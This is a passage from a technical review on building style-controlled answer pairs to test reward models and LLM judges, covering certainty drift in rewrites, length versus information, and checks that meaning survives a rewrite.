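The exact rates are uncertain because they include slight changes, on which people often disagree. When 129 people judged a sample of the pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The LLM judge still matched the average human opinion more closely than a typical annotator did. Random mistakes by the judge could inflate the rates, but they wouldn't explain why increases are more common than decreases. Shortening may explain part of this imbalance, since deleting "may" or "our results suggest"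 makes a text shorter, but Belem and colleagues found that length did not account for the whole effect.

A different request can make the rewrite less certain instead. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, had 12 models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. The prompt asked for text that would hold up under peer review. GPT-6-astra softened 38% of the original claims and retracted another 7.9%. In paragraphs that analyzed results, it wrote 1.30 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals and 0.08 in Claude Opus 5.5's revisions.

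When the prompt asked only for polishing, none of the models added unsupported qualifications. When it asked for scientific accuracy without mentioning reviewers, GPT-6-astra added them at about 80% of its peer-review level. Adding "make sure the answer is accurate" to a style instruction may therefore produce extra caveats, although Liao and colleagues did not test style rewrites.

Some of these changes were improvements. Two PhD students checked a sample of GPT-6-astra's changes against the full papers. They agreed that 18 of the changes were retractions, and both considered 13 of these warranted and one unnecessary. The added qualifications were less useful. The students checked 60 of them, from three models, and both considered 36 redundant.

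The qualifications also affected scores. When Liao and colleagues deleted them from 144 rewrites, the average overall score from two LLM reviewers fell by 0.82 on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores fell further when more words were deleted, so lost content may explain part of the drop. Four human readers, by contrast, found GPT-6-astra's more defensive rewrites harder to read than its polished ones.

### Repeated rewriting

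Off-target changes can build up when a pair needs more than one rewrite, for example when a researcher changes an answer's length and then its formatting. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share it made less certain stayed roughly level. In the scientific sentences, most of the change happened in the first paraphrase.

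Laban and colleagues had 19 models edit documents and then undo the edits, for instance by splitting an accounting ledger into several files and merging them again. Restoring the original perfectly would score 100. The three best models scored between 94 and 97 after one such round trip, and between 72 and 81 after ten. More than 80% of their losses came from occasional round trips that each lowered the score by at least 10 points, so a model can edit several documents almost perfectly and then badly damage the next. The best models mostly corrupted content instead of deleting it, which makes the damage harder to notice. Most style rewrites are less complex than these tasks, so they probably cause smaller losses.

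Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, show how far a text can drift when a small model translates it repeatedly. Llama-3.1-8B translated a news item into Thai and back 100 times. The original reported a fine for a lorry driver whose load had fallen off and wrecked a car. In the final version, a small car received compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion. In other tests, making the model's word choices less random reduced this kind of drift. But Belem and colleagues found that removing the randomness increased distortion of certainty by 9% to 20%, and most of the additional changes raised certainty.

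Losing detail in a rewrite matters if the evaluator relies on that detail. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased clinical notes over five rounds. Predictions of hospital readmission stayed about as good, but diagnosis coding got steadily worse because it relies on fine clinical details.

Repeated rewriting also reveals habits that are hard to see in a single rewrite. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) warns that biases too small to matter in one output can grow over a chain of outputs. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), models paraphrased texts 15 times in a row and settled into a small set of recurring wordings. Purely random changes would have made the wordings increasingly varied.

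### Random and systematic errors

Reber and colleagues define the rewrite error for a single answer as:

ε = R(x, rewrite) − R(x, counterfactual)

R is the reward model's score and x is the prompt, as in the formula for the treatment effect. Nobody can calculate the error for a particular pair, because the counterfactual version is never available. But when the rewriter adds the target attribute to a set of answers, the measured effect is the true effect plus the average error.

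Suppose the true effect of using a list is 0, and the errors vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows the expected result and the approximate 95% margin of error:

| Average rewrite error | With 100 pairs | With 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 ± 0.1 | 0 ± 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 0.1 ± 0.01 |

A larger sample brings the result closer to the truth if the errors are random and average out to 0, but it makes the wrong answer look more certain if they average 0.1.

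The measured effect of a feature also depends on whether the rewriter adds or removes it. In the earlier example, the rewriter corrected mistakes while adding lists, so lists appeared to raise the score. If it had corrected the same mistakes while removing lists, the versions without lists would have scored higher, and lists would have appeared to lower the score.

A better prompt can make errors less systematic but still leave many of them. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve meaning, invent nothing and keep the original certainty, about 40% of the rewrites still changed the certainty, though increases and decreases became about equally common. The average score may still shift, because an evaluator may react more strongly to one direction. For example, if 20% of rewrites sound more certain and gain 0.3 points each, and another 20% sound less certain and lose 0.1 points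 each, the average score rises by 0.04.

Random errors also don't cancel in every kind of test. An invariance test counts how often a judge's verdict changes, in either direction. Suppose a judge ignores style, but off-target changes turn 5% of its verdicts from a loss into a win and another 5% from a win into a loss. The average effect is 0, but only 90% of the verdicts stay the same, so the judge appears sensitive to style. Testing more pairs would not bring that figure closer to 100%.

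## Can length be changed while the content stays the same?

A small change in length can leave the content intact, but a large one rarely does. A program can change an answer's format by turning sentences into bullet points while keeping every word. Lengthening an answer requires new words, and most new words add meaning, so length is the hardest attribute to isolate.

### Padding, elaborating, summarizing and truncating

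Researchers use "changing length" to mean four different operations. Padding adds words without adding claims, and elaborating adds details, examples or explanations. Summarizing restates the answer in fewer words, and truncating cuts off the end.

Suppose a user asks what is unusual about Venus, and the original answer makes three claims:

| Version | Answer | Words | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Venus is the hottest planet in the Solar System. It spins backwards. It has no moons. | 16 | 3 |
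| Padded | Venus is the hottest of all the planets in the Solar System. The direction in which the planet spins is backwards. The number of moons that it has is zero. | 30 | The same 3 |
| Elaborated | Venus is the hottest planet in the Solar System, at about 465°C. It spins backwards, so the Sun rises in the west. It has no moons, and neither does Mercury. | 30 | 6 |
| Summarized | Venus is a very hot planet, spins backwards and has no moons. | 12 | 3, one of them weaker |
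| Truncated | Venus is the hottest planet in the Solar System. It spins backwards. | 12 | 2 |

The padded and elaborated versions have the same number of words, but the elaborated version has twice as many claims. If an evaluator prefers the elaborated version to the original, it may be responding to the three new facts.

Counting claims doesn't catch every change either. The summary still makes three claims, but "the hottest planet in the Solar System" has become "a very hot planet". Deleting words can also make a claim stronger, even when none of them is a hedge such as "may". Without "in the Solar System", the original's first sentence would be about all planets and would be false, since astronomers have found hotter planets around other stars.

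A text can be shortened without losing content until it has no spare words left. For example, "Venus is the Solar System's hottest planet, spins backwards and has no moons" keeps all three claims in 13 words. Padding can be added indefinitely without changing the content, but it makes the writing worse. An evaluator could mark down "The number of moons that it has is zero" for being clumsy, regardless of how it treats length.

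### How annotators read lengthened sentences

For their invariance test, Chen and colleagues had a language model make five kinds of edits that were meant to leave a scientific claim unchanged. Two of these added length. Padding was supposed to use grammar alone, for instance by spelling out an abbreviation. Elaboration was supposed to add a clause that renamed or restated something already in the sentence. They also instructed the model to stay within 10% of the original length.

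Three annotators saw each original next to its edited version, without knowing which was which. They judged whether either sentence claimed more than the evidence supported. Chen and colleagues had decided in advance to exclude any kind of edit for which the average agreement between pairs of annotators was below 0.75.

| Edit | Sentence pairs | Agreement | Pairs used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 20 | 1.000 | 20 |
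| More formal wording | 55 | 0.976 | 54 |
| Order of clauses | 23 | 0.971 | 22 |
| Padding | 59 | 0.689 | 0 |
| Elaboration | 33 | 0.404 | 0 |

The three annotators almost always agreed that changes to formatting, formality and order didn't alter the claim. But the agreement figures imply that all three gave the same answer for only 32 of the 59 padded sentences and 4 of the 33 elaborated ones. Chen and colleagues excluded both kinds, so the high invariance they found in LLM judges doesn't cover changes in length.

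For 31 of the 46 length edits in a first batch (67.4%), a majority of annotators thought the edit had changed how much the sentence claimed. This was partly because the model had added phrases that looked like empty filler but weren't, such as "as is often observed", "in practice" and "as is well known". "As is often observed", for example, asserts that people have observed something often, which the evidence may not show.

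Chen and colleagues revised the prompt three times, but the model kept adding such phrases. They then wrote a program to check every edit against a fixed list of forbidden phrases. In a new batch of 46 edits that passed this filter, the rate fell to 10.9%. The filter works because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. But it catches only phrases on the list, so a new fact in ordinary words would get through.

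Removing the filler did not raise the annotators' agreement on the length edits, which was 0.601 before the filter and 0.572 after it. One annotator still thought that 32 of the 46 filtered edits changed the claim, while the other two almost never thought so. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this difference, because the same annotator had agreed with the others at a rate of 0.877 on the main batch.

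The dispute was about added descriptions, as when "aerosols" became "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". Chen and colleagues had not told the annotators how to treat these. They later added a rule that such a description does not change the claim, but did not apply it to the existing labels. The dissenting annotator has a reasonable case, because sea spray and desert dust are aerosols too, so the longer phrase asserts that these particular aerosols were designed. Someone who has read the whole article may already know this, but the original sentence doesn't state it.

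The two batches add up to the 92 length edits in the table, so the agreement figures for padding and elaboration seem to combine filtered and unfiltered sentences. These figures probably don't show how well a filtered set of purely padded sentences would do. But tests of length bias usually change length by much more than 10%. The answers in Soumik's expansion pairs, for example, nearly tripled in average length, which leaves far more room for new claims.

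### The exercise example

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested preferences for length and four other features. To create long answers, they told GPT-4o to make the original longer "but change *nothing* else". No model can follow this instruction literally, so GPT-4o could either pad the answer or elaborate on it. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the goal as adding redundant phrases, but their example is mostly elaboration.

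The example answers a question about the health benefits of regular exercise. The short answer has 10 words and makes three claims: exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long answer has 41 words and changes all three:

| Short answer | Long answer | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Regular exercise | Consistent activity, particularly jogging or cycling "for at least 30 minutes daily" | Adds examples and an amount |
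| Improves cardiovascular health | People "may experience" better cardiovascular function | Makes the benefit less certain |
| Strengthens muscles | Strengthens muscles "through resistance training" | Adds a method, which differs from the jogging and cycling at the start |
| Reduces stress | Notably reduces levels of cortisol, a hormone associated with stress | Adds a biological detail and the size of the effect |

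The "may" applies to all three benefits, so the long answer is both more detailed and less certain. It also uses jargon, such as "muscular fortification", which is another of the five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues test separately. An evaluator might choose this answer for its length, practical advice or vocabulary, or reject it for its hedging or awkward style.

For the test pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen each answer and then shorten the result, and they compared these two rewrites. If the first rewrite added facts and the second removed them, the pair still differs in content. The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while the majority of three people preferred it in 33.7%. This suggests that the models reward something that people don't, which could be length, added detail or a more technical style.

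Annotators also disagreed more about length than about any other feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted a unanimous vote as 100% agreement and a two-to-one vote as 67%, and the average for length was 71.9%. Random choices would have averaged about 75%. The human label for any single pair is therefore unreliable, although the overall preference for shorter answers is probably real.

### The information account of length preference

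Early work treated the preference for long answers as a plain error. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plotted a reward model's scores for 4,000 answers against their lengths and found a strong correlation. It argues that this contradicts what people want, because length alone doesn't make an answer helpful. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that human annotators may unconsciously associate length with quality, and that reward models then learn length as a shortcut.

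Hu, Song and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue instead that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. They split the quality of an answer into two parts:

Q(z|x) ∝ D(z|x) + H(z|x)

- z is the answer and x is the question.
- Q is the quality of the answer as the evaluator perceives it.
- D is desirability, which includes correctness and consistency and does not depend on length.
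- H is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length.

They measure information mass with conditional entropy, which does not depend on whether the information is true or relevant. In their experiments, illogical answers and answers full of unrelated details had about the same information mass as normal answers but lost to them.

To test the role of information, one experiment used GPT-4 both to write concise, normal and detailed answers and to judge them. Detailed answers won most often and concise ones least often, as expected whether the judge prefers length or information. The experiment also included answers pasted three times in a row. This tripled their length without adding information, and they lost more often than they won. A judge that chose by length alone would have picked them. The judge may still have a mild preference for length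 but penalize repetition more.

Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4 write answers in five ranges of length and compared them with its usual answers, which averaged 364 words:

| Average length | Win rate | Entropy per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 146 words | 20.7% | 0.506 |
| 355 words | 47.3% | 0.576 |
| 541 words | 62.6% | 0.605 |
| 708 words | 71.2% | 0.622 |
| 913 words | 67.0% | 0.635 |

The win rate falls in the last row even though length and entropy are still rising, so neither explains the results by itself. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, for example because very long answers are less consistent. This is plausible, but a separate measurement of desirability would make it more convincing.

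The five sets of answers are the basis of AdapAlpaca, a modified version of the AlpacaEval benchmark. AdapAlpaca picks a reference from the same 200-word range as the answer under test, instead of correcting for length afterwards.

Hu and colleagues used AdapAlpaca to study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO increased the average length of answers from the 70-billion-parameter model TÜLU 2 from 184 to 267 words. It raised the model's win rate by 8.3 percentage points on AlpacaEval and by 7.0 on AdapAlpaca, which matches answer lengths, so most of the improvement remained when length was controlled.

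AdapAlpaca matches lengths only approximately, so a 210-word answer can be compared with a 390-word reference. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fitting a reference to a given length may change its meaning or quality. Two answers of equal length can also contain different amounts of information, so AdapAlpaca can reduce the influence of length without showing why longer answers win.

Correlations in ordinary answers don't settle the question either. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that a doubling of length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better on one dataset. The analysis compared answers to the same question ranked by the same judge and accounted for which model wrote them, but longer answers may still have been more informative.

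Some of the extra words in model answers carry information, though the user may not need it. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025), two people annotated 500 answers by hand. The answers consisted mainly of the minimal answer and additional information, but about 18% was irrelevant and 5% was conversational filler. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), most models wrote far more than the experts, whose answers averaged 536 words. The extra text was largely headings, general background and explanations of undisputed points.

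### Evidence that separates information from length

To separate the two accounts, a test has to vary length while holding information constant, or the reverse. The Venus answers show how this could work. Suppose a reward model gives a points for each claim and b points for each word, and nothing else affects the score:

- Padded minus original: 14b
- Elaborated minus padded: 3a
- Elaborated minus original: 3a + 14b

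If a is 0.2 and b is 0, the elaborated answer scores 0.6 more than the original. Comparing only these two versions would suggest a reward of about 0.04 per extra word, although the model gives no reward for length. The padded version reveals the mistake because it scores the same as the original. With real evaluators, the padded version's score would also reflect any penalty for clumsy writing.

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, come close to comparing elaborated and padded answers. They studied judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. GPT-4o, without seeing the image, first labeled which answer was more informative. They then calculated how much more often a judge agreed with people when people preferred the more informative answer than when they preferred the less informative one. For GPT-4o as the judge, agreement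 was 85.3% in the first case and 26.3% in the second, a gap of 59 percentage points. They repeated the calculation on pairs of nearly equal length:

| Judge | Gap, all pairs | Gap, similar length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 44.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 40.6 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 52.9 | 40.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 60.2 | 36.7 |

Most of the gap remained, so these judges favor answers that look more informative even when they aren't longer. Zou and colleagues call this preference the root cause of length bias, but showing that would also require comparing equally informative answers of different lengths. They measure informativeness by having a language model rate helpfulness, relevance, depth and detail, so their measure may partly reflect what LLM judges like in general.

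A preference for information can also lead to bad verdicts. In one example, the question asks for the name of a park, but the image doesn't show the name. The judge chooses an answer that gives a specific, wrong name over one that correctly says the name isn't visible.

Some evidence also suggests that certain judges reward length itself. For example, three judges preferred the longer answers in Soumik's expansion pairs. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) accounts for how distinctive an answer's content is and still finds a strong preference for length in Gemma and Qwen judges, but almost none in a Skywork reward model. Distinctiveness captures only part of an answer's information, so some of the remaining preference could be for content.

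Math problems allow a more controlled test because a solution can become longer while its final answer stays the same. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) collected correct and incorrect solutions to grade-school problems, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. They then had Llama-3.1-8B expand the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct one has been expanded.

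An older reward model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance at choosing short correct solutions over incorrect ones, but it usually preferred the long correct solutions. It was apparently rewarding the extra text, since it couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones at normal length. The extra text could include useful explanation, so even this test doesn't fully separate length from information.

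Several newer reward models had the opposite bias and chose the correct solution less often when it was long. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove the preference for verbose answers from the training data went too far. If they are right, correcting for length bias has led these models to prefer some short wrong answers to long correct ones. However, some of the drop could come from errors that Llama-3.1-8B introduced while expanding the solutions.

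## How can an evaluator check that the meaning survived?

Researchers check whether a rewrite kept the meaning by comparing its words or embeddings with the original's, testing whether each text implies the other, matching individual claims, or asking an LLM judge or a person. A rewrite preserves content only if it asserts exactly what the original asserted, with the same certainty. Most of these checks catch large changes in meaning, but several can miss a change from "may" to "will".

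### Word overlap and embedding similarity

The simplest check counts the words or short phrases that two texts share. BLEU, a score first developed for machine translation, works this way. It gives an exact copy a perfect score and marks down any rewording, even one that keeps the meaning. Changing "may" to "will" in "The drug may reduce pain in adults" keeps six of the seven words but makes the claim much stronger. "In grown-ups, this medicine might ease pain" means nearly the same as the original but shares only two words with it.

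Embeddings handle synonyms better, so "drug" and "medicine" count as close. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. But as with the student essays, embeddings also reflect style, and reversing a claim may barely change them. A faithful rewrite in a very different tone can therefore score lower than an unfaithful one in the original tone.

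Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *Mind the Style Gap*, built a test set around this problem. For each source sentence, they made one rewrite that changed the style a lot but kept the content, and another that changed the style less but contained a deliberate error. One task was to make the headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President" more positive:

- **Content kept:** "The Great Presidents of China and Brazilian strengthen important ties over lunch."
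- **Content changed:** "The President of China enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady."

A check based on word overlap picks the rewrite with the wrong guest, which repeats six of the headline's seven words, over the one with the right guest, which repeats only three.

The full set has 500 rewrites covering six kinds of style change. GPT-4o-mini generated 400 of them, and the researchers wrote the other 100. Three people rated how well each rewrite preserved the content. The table shows how closely several automatic scores correlate with such human ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. The figures come from the first version of *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (2025). The column for older data averages results from five datasets.

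| Check | Older data | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (word overlap) | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Cosine similarity of sentence embeddings | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore (embeddings compared word by word) | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| BLEURT (a trained similarity model) | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| QuestEval (questions and answers about both texts) | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 70B as a judge | 0.64 | 0.82 |

BERTScore and BLEURT look slightly better than an LLM judge on the older data but are far worse on the new set. Pauli and colleagues suggest that this weakness did not show on the older data because its rewrites came from style-transfer systems, whose good rewrites tended to stay close to the source and whose bad ones tended to stray from it. Similarity to the source could then predict the human rating without measuring meaning.

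This matters beyond one paper because correlation with human ratings is a common way to validate such metrics. For example, *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, by Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, uses it for sentiment changes and detoxification in English, Hindi and Bengali. A high correlation shows that a metric works on rewrites like those in the data, but a researcher who asks for a bigger change of style may get different kinds of rewrites.

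The new set somewhat exaggerates the problem because, by design, its faithful rewrites change the style a lot and its erroneous ones change it little. Ordinary rewrites will follow that pattern less consistently. But if a preservation score drops whenever the style changes, filtering by that score removes the pairs with the largest style changes and keeps those in which the rewriter changed very little. The remaining pairs would understate the effect of style.

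Pauli and colleagues conclude that a preservation check has to take the requested style into account. Besides the LLM judge, they tested a cheaper method that uses a small language model:

C = (1/n) Σ log max(p_style, p_paraphrase, p_repeat)

- n is the number of tokens in the rewrite, and the sum runs over all of them.
- p_style is the probability the model gives a token when its instruction is to rewrite the source in the target style.
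- p_paraphrase and p_repeat are the probabilities when the instruction is to paraphrase the source or to repeat it.

A token lowers the score only if it is unlikely under all three instructions. "First lady" should be unlikely under each of them, because nothing in the source or the request calls for it. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this method reached a correlation of 0.57 on the whole set, but the correlation on the sentiment headlines was 0.09, indistinguishable from zero.

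Taking style into account can also let changes in meaning pass unnoticed. The headline that supposedly kept its content says that the presidents "strengthen important ties", which is not in the source. Someone who regards this phrase as part of a positive tone will accept it, even though it is a new claim about what the lunch achieved. Likewise, a request for more persuasive writing makes words such as "always" and "proven" more likely, so the formula may discount the changes in certainty that an evaluator needs to find.

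### Entailment and claim matching

Text A entails text B if B must be true whenever A is true. "The drug will reduce pain" entails "The drug may reduce pain", but the reverse does not hold. An evaluator therefore has to test both directions:

| Change in the rewrite | Original entails rewrite | Rewrite entails original |
|---|---|---|
| Wording only | Yes | Yes |
| Adds a fact | No | Yes |
| Drops a fact | Yes | No |
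| "May" becomes "will" | No | Yes |
| "Will" becomes "may" | Yes | No |

In practice a trained model judges whether each version entails the other, and it can be wrong. It usually returns a score for each direction, and averaging the two discards useful information. Scores of 1.0 and 0.6 average 0.8, and so do two scores of 0.8, but only the uneven pair suggests that the rewriter consistently added or dropped something. Entailment also ignores changes that don't affect what is true. If a rewriter makes an answer shorter and also ruder, each version can still entail the other, although the rudeness may affect a judge's verdict.

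Claim matching breaks both answers into short statements and looks for each statement in the other answer. QuestEval similarly generates questions and compares the answers found in the two texts. A mismatch points to a specific missing or added fact. But splitting an answer into claims can lose the relations between them. "The ambulance came late because of the snow" yields two statements, that the ambulance came late and that there was snow. "It snowed, and the ambulance came late" yields the same two statements, even though it leaves out the causal link.

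The splitting step can also remove the words that express certainty. In the earlier foil example, GPT-4o weakened "will definitely keep them from heating" to "can keep them from heating up". If the splitter records both as "foil keeps them from heating", they match. The comparison can detect a change in certainty only if each extracted statement keeps its qualifiers.

### Content rules and high similarity scores

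A researcher can also try to prevent content changes by giving the rewriter detailed rules. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, did this to test whether LLM reviewers favor confident writing. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, in a high-confidence and a low-confidence version. They also made versions with features of native and non-native English. The prompts included these rules:

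- Keep every fact, claim, result, number and citation, and introduce nothing new.
- Copy technical terms and names word for word.
- Keep the length about the same.
- In the confidence versions, don't change the certainty of statements about earlier work.
- Remove references to appendices.

Removing references to appendices slightly changes a paper's content. The change applies to both versions of the paper, so it shouldn't favor either, but it complicates a comparison with the unedited paper.

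Macharla Vasu and colleagues then compared each version with the original using embeddings of short passages, since embeddings of whole documents can make long texts look too similar. They also used TF-IDF, which measures word overlap and gives more weight to distinctive words, and AlignScore, a trained measure of factual consistency. They ran AlignScore in both directions and averaged the results.

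| Measure | High-confidence version | Low-confidence version |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges per 1,000 words | 0.8 | 13.6 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| TF-IDF similarity | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| AlignScore | 0.965 | 0.895 |
| Sentences identical to the original | 80.2% | 71.9% |

The low-confidence papers contain 17 times as many hedges, but their embedding similarity is only 0.001 lower. Embedding similarity would therefore barely change if a rewriter hedged every result in a paper. AlignScore is more sensitive to such wording. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues removed hedges and boosters (words such as "clearly" that signal certainty), the low-confidence score rose from 0.895 to 0.935. The original score was 0.105 below 1, and these words account for 0.040 of that gap. The rest could come from other changes or from AlignScore's errors.

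Unchanged sentences also raise the averages. If AlignScore is a simple average over sentences and every identical sentence scores 1, the altered sentences in the low-confidence papers average only about 0.63. In a paper of 250 sentences, completely reversing one claim would lower such an average by 0.004. Researchers are therefore more likely to find damaged claims by checking the lowest-scoring sentences than by checking the document's average.

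The scores can miss changes in meaning, as the sample rewrites of passages from the study's own text show. The original says that papers in different styles "also differ" in content and quality, but the high-confidence version says that they "invariably differ", which rules out exceptions. The high-confidence version also changes the statement that a rewrite "should preserve" the scientific content to say that it "preserves" it, turning a requirement into a statement of fact.

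Macharla Vasu and colleagues distinguish the confidence of the wording from the strength of the claim, and they instructed the rewriter to change only the wording. The two are hard to separate, because readers judge how strong a claim is from its wording. All six LLM reviewers scored the high-confidence version higher more often than they scored the low-confidence version higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, favored the high-confidence version for 40% of the papers and the low-confidence version for 6%. These results are good evidence that expressed certainty affects review scores, but weaker evidence that scores change while the content stays the same, since certainty is part of the content under the strict standard.

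In a follow-up test, a program added hedges to the high-confidence papers and left the surrounding text alone. Scores fell for all three reviewers, which makes it less likely that unrelated changes by Claude Opus 5 caused the earlier result.

### One changed word inside a wider rewrite

An LLM judge can read both texts and explain its verdict, and Llama 3 agreed well with people on the test set with planted errors. But a planted error such as swapping a president for a first lady is large. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested LLM judges on smaller errors.

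Kaliutau selected 80 passages of 47 to 262 words and changed one expression in each. Forty of the edits altered certainty, as when "may" becomes "will". Another 29 altered frequency or quantity, such as "some streams" becoming "all streams", and 11 altered precision, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent". Four judges then assessed every edit in three conditions:

- **Bare edit:** the original passage with only that expression changed.
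- **Wider rewrite:** a version in which Gemma 4 31B reworded every other sentence but kept the edited sentence word for word.
- **Rewrite plus checklist:** the same rewritten passage, with extra instructions for the judge. These listed what to check, including qualifications, frequency and scope, and told the judge to reject any change in certainty even if the gist was the same.

Each time, the judge saw the source next to the edited passage and two controls. One control differed from the source only in its heading, so the judge should approve it. The other explicitly denied the source, so the judge should reject it. The judge should also reject every edited passage, which makes each approval in this table an error:

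| Judge | Bare edit | Wider rewrite | Rewrite plus checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Kaliutau measured each effect using only passages with a usable verdict in both of the conditions compared. Wider rewriting raised false approvals by 60.0 percentage points for DeepSeek, 35.1 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 23.3 for GLM. The checklist lowered them by 76.0 points for DeepSeek, 54.5 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 24.0 for GLM. No passage's verdict changed in the opposite direction in either comparison.

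Of the 960 planned calls, 36 produced no usable verdict. Even if every missing verdict had gone against the result, wider rewriting would still have raised false approvals by at least 15 points for each of the four judges, with the smallest increase for GLM. Only three of the eight comparisons met the minimum standards Kaliutau had set for complete data and for correct verdicts on the controls. The other five fell short mainly because they had too few complete pairs, but the effects are large enough that this doesn't change the overall conclusion.

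With a bare edit, the planted change is the only difference between the two texts. In the wider rewrites, nearly all the other sentences differ too, which probably makes the planted change easier to miss. A judge can also notice the change and decide that it doesn't matter, as happened with a passage about everyday objects.

The edit changed "often" to "always" in the source passage's claim that "we often mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek rejected this edit on its own because the new word altered the meaning. It approved the wider rewrite, which contained the same edited sentence, and explained that the "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" left the overall meaning intact. When given the checklist, it rejected the same rewrite and cited the change in frequency.

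DeepSeek also flagged a change of scope in the last claim. In the source, "much of what we 'know'" depends on other people's knowledge. In the rewrite, our expertise is "merely a byproduct of the hidden labor of others". Dropping "much" widens the claim, and adding "merely" makes it more dismissive. Kaliutau hadn't planted either change.

Kaliutau looked for similar cases in the reasons the judges gave when they wrongly approved the wider rewrites. Both the original word and its replacement appeared in 13 of Qwen's 27 reasons, 8 of DeepSeek's 60, 5 of GLM's 18 and none of Gemma's 61. These counts are a rough guide, because a reason can mention both words without comparing them. They suggest that Qwen often detected the change but approved the rewrite anyway, while Gemma may have failed to detect it more often.

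The basic instructions allowed this tolerance because they required a candidate to preserve the source's meaning without specifying how small a change would count. Some false approvals may therefore reflect a looser standard rather than careless reading. The changed claim enters the test either way, so the result is equally bad for anyone building style-controlled pairs.

### What the checklist result leaves open

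A judge that rejected every rewrite would have a false-approval rate of zero, so interpreting the checklist results also requires knowing how often the judges accept faithful rewrites. Kaliutau did not measure this. The only control that should have passed was a copy with a different heading, which is much easier to recognize as faithful than a full paraphrase. With the checklist, GLM accepted just 69 of 77 such copies.

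For example, suppose a researcher has 1,000 rewrites, of which 200 change a claim. The first row uses a false-approval rate of 35%, close to Qwen's rate without the checklist. The other two assume a checklist that catches every changed claim:

| Check | Faithful rewrites approved | Changed rewrites approved | Share of approved rewrites with a changed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 760 of 800 | 70 of 200 | 8.4% |
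| Checklist, few wrong rejections | 760 of 800 | 0 of 200 | 0% |
| Checklist, many wrong rejections | 240 of 800 | 0 of 200 | 0% |

In the last row, the researcher loses 560 good rewrites. The 240 that remain may be unusual, for instance because they stay closest to the original wording. Kaliutau's data fit both versions of the checklist, so anyone using such a checklist should also test it on full paraphrases that people have confirmed are faithful.

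Such paraphrases may be scarce. One reviewer, who had not seen the verdicts, examined 24 of the wider rewrites and found a possible change beyond the planted one in 20. Gemma, which wrote them, had been told to keep every fact and qualification. In another rewrite, the sentence after a planted "always" gave an explicit exception, so it was unclear whether the "always" still ruled out exceptions. The planted change remained clear in 22 of the 24.

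The additional changes make the false approvals more serious, because a judge that approved a rewrite usually had more than one reason to reject it. They also make the checklist's success harder to interpret, because the judge may have rejected some rewrites for an unplanned change and still missed the planted one. Gemma was the study's only rewriter and also judged its own rewrites, but its 34 approvals of bare edits show that it was lenient even toward passages it hadn't reworded.

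### Human ratings and equivalence tests

People can also compare the two texts, but the result depends on what they are asked. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how LLM judges react to seven kinds of cue, including length and tone. For length and tone, they used a language model to reword the answers, and they say the factual content stayed the same.

To check for a loss of quality, they sampled 250 pairs for length and 250 for tone. Six computer science graduate students took part, and three of them rated each pair. On a scale where 1 means the rewrite is much worse, 3 means the two answers are equivalent and 5 means the rewrite is much better, the results were:

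| Aspect | Length: average | Length: ratings of 1 or 2 | Tone: average | Tone: ratings of 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency | 3.01 | 2.4% | 3.02 | 2.1% |
| Logical coherence | 2.98 | 3.6% | 2.99 | 2.9% |
| Completeness | 2.96 | 4.7% | 3.01 | 2.5% |
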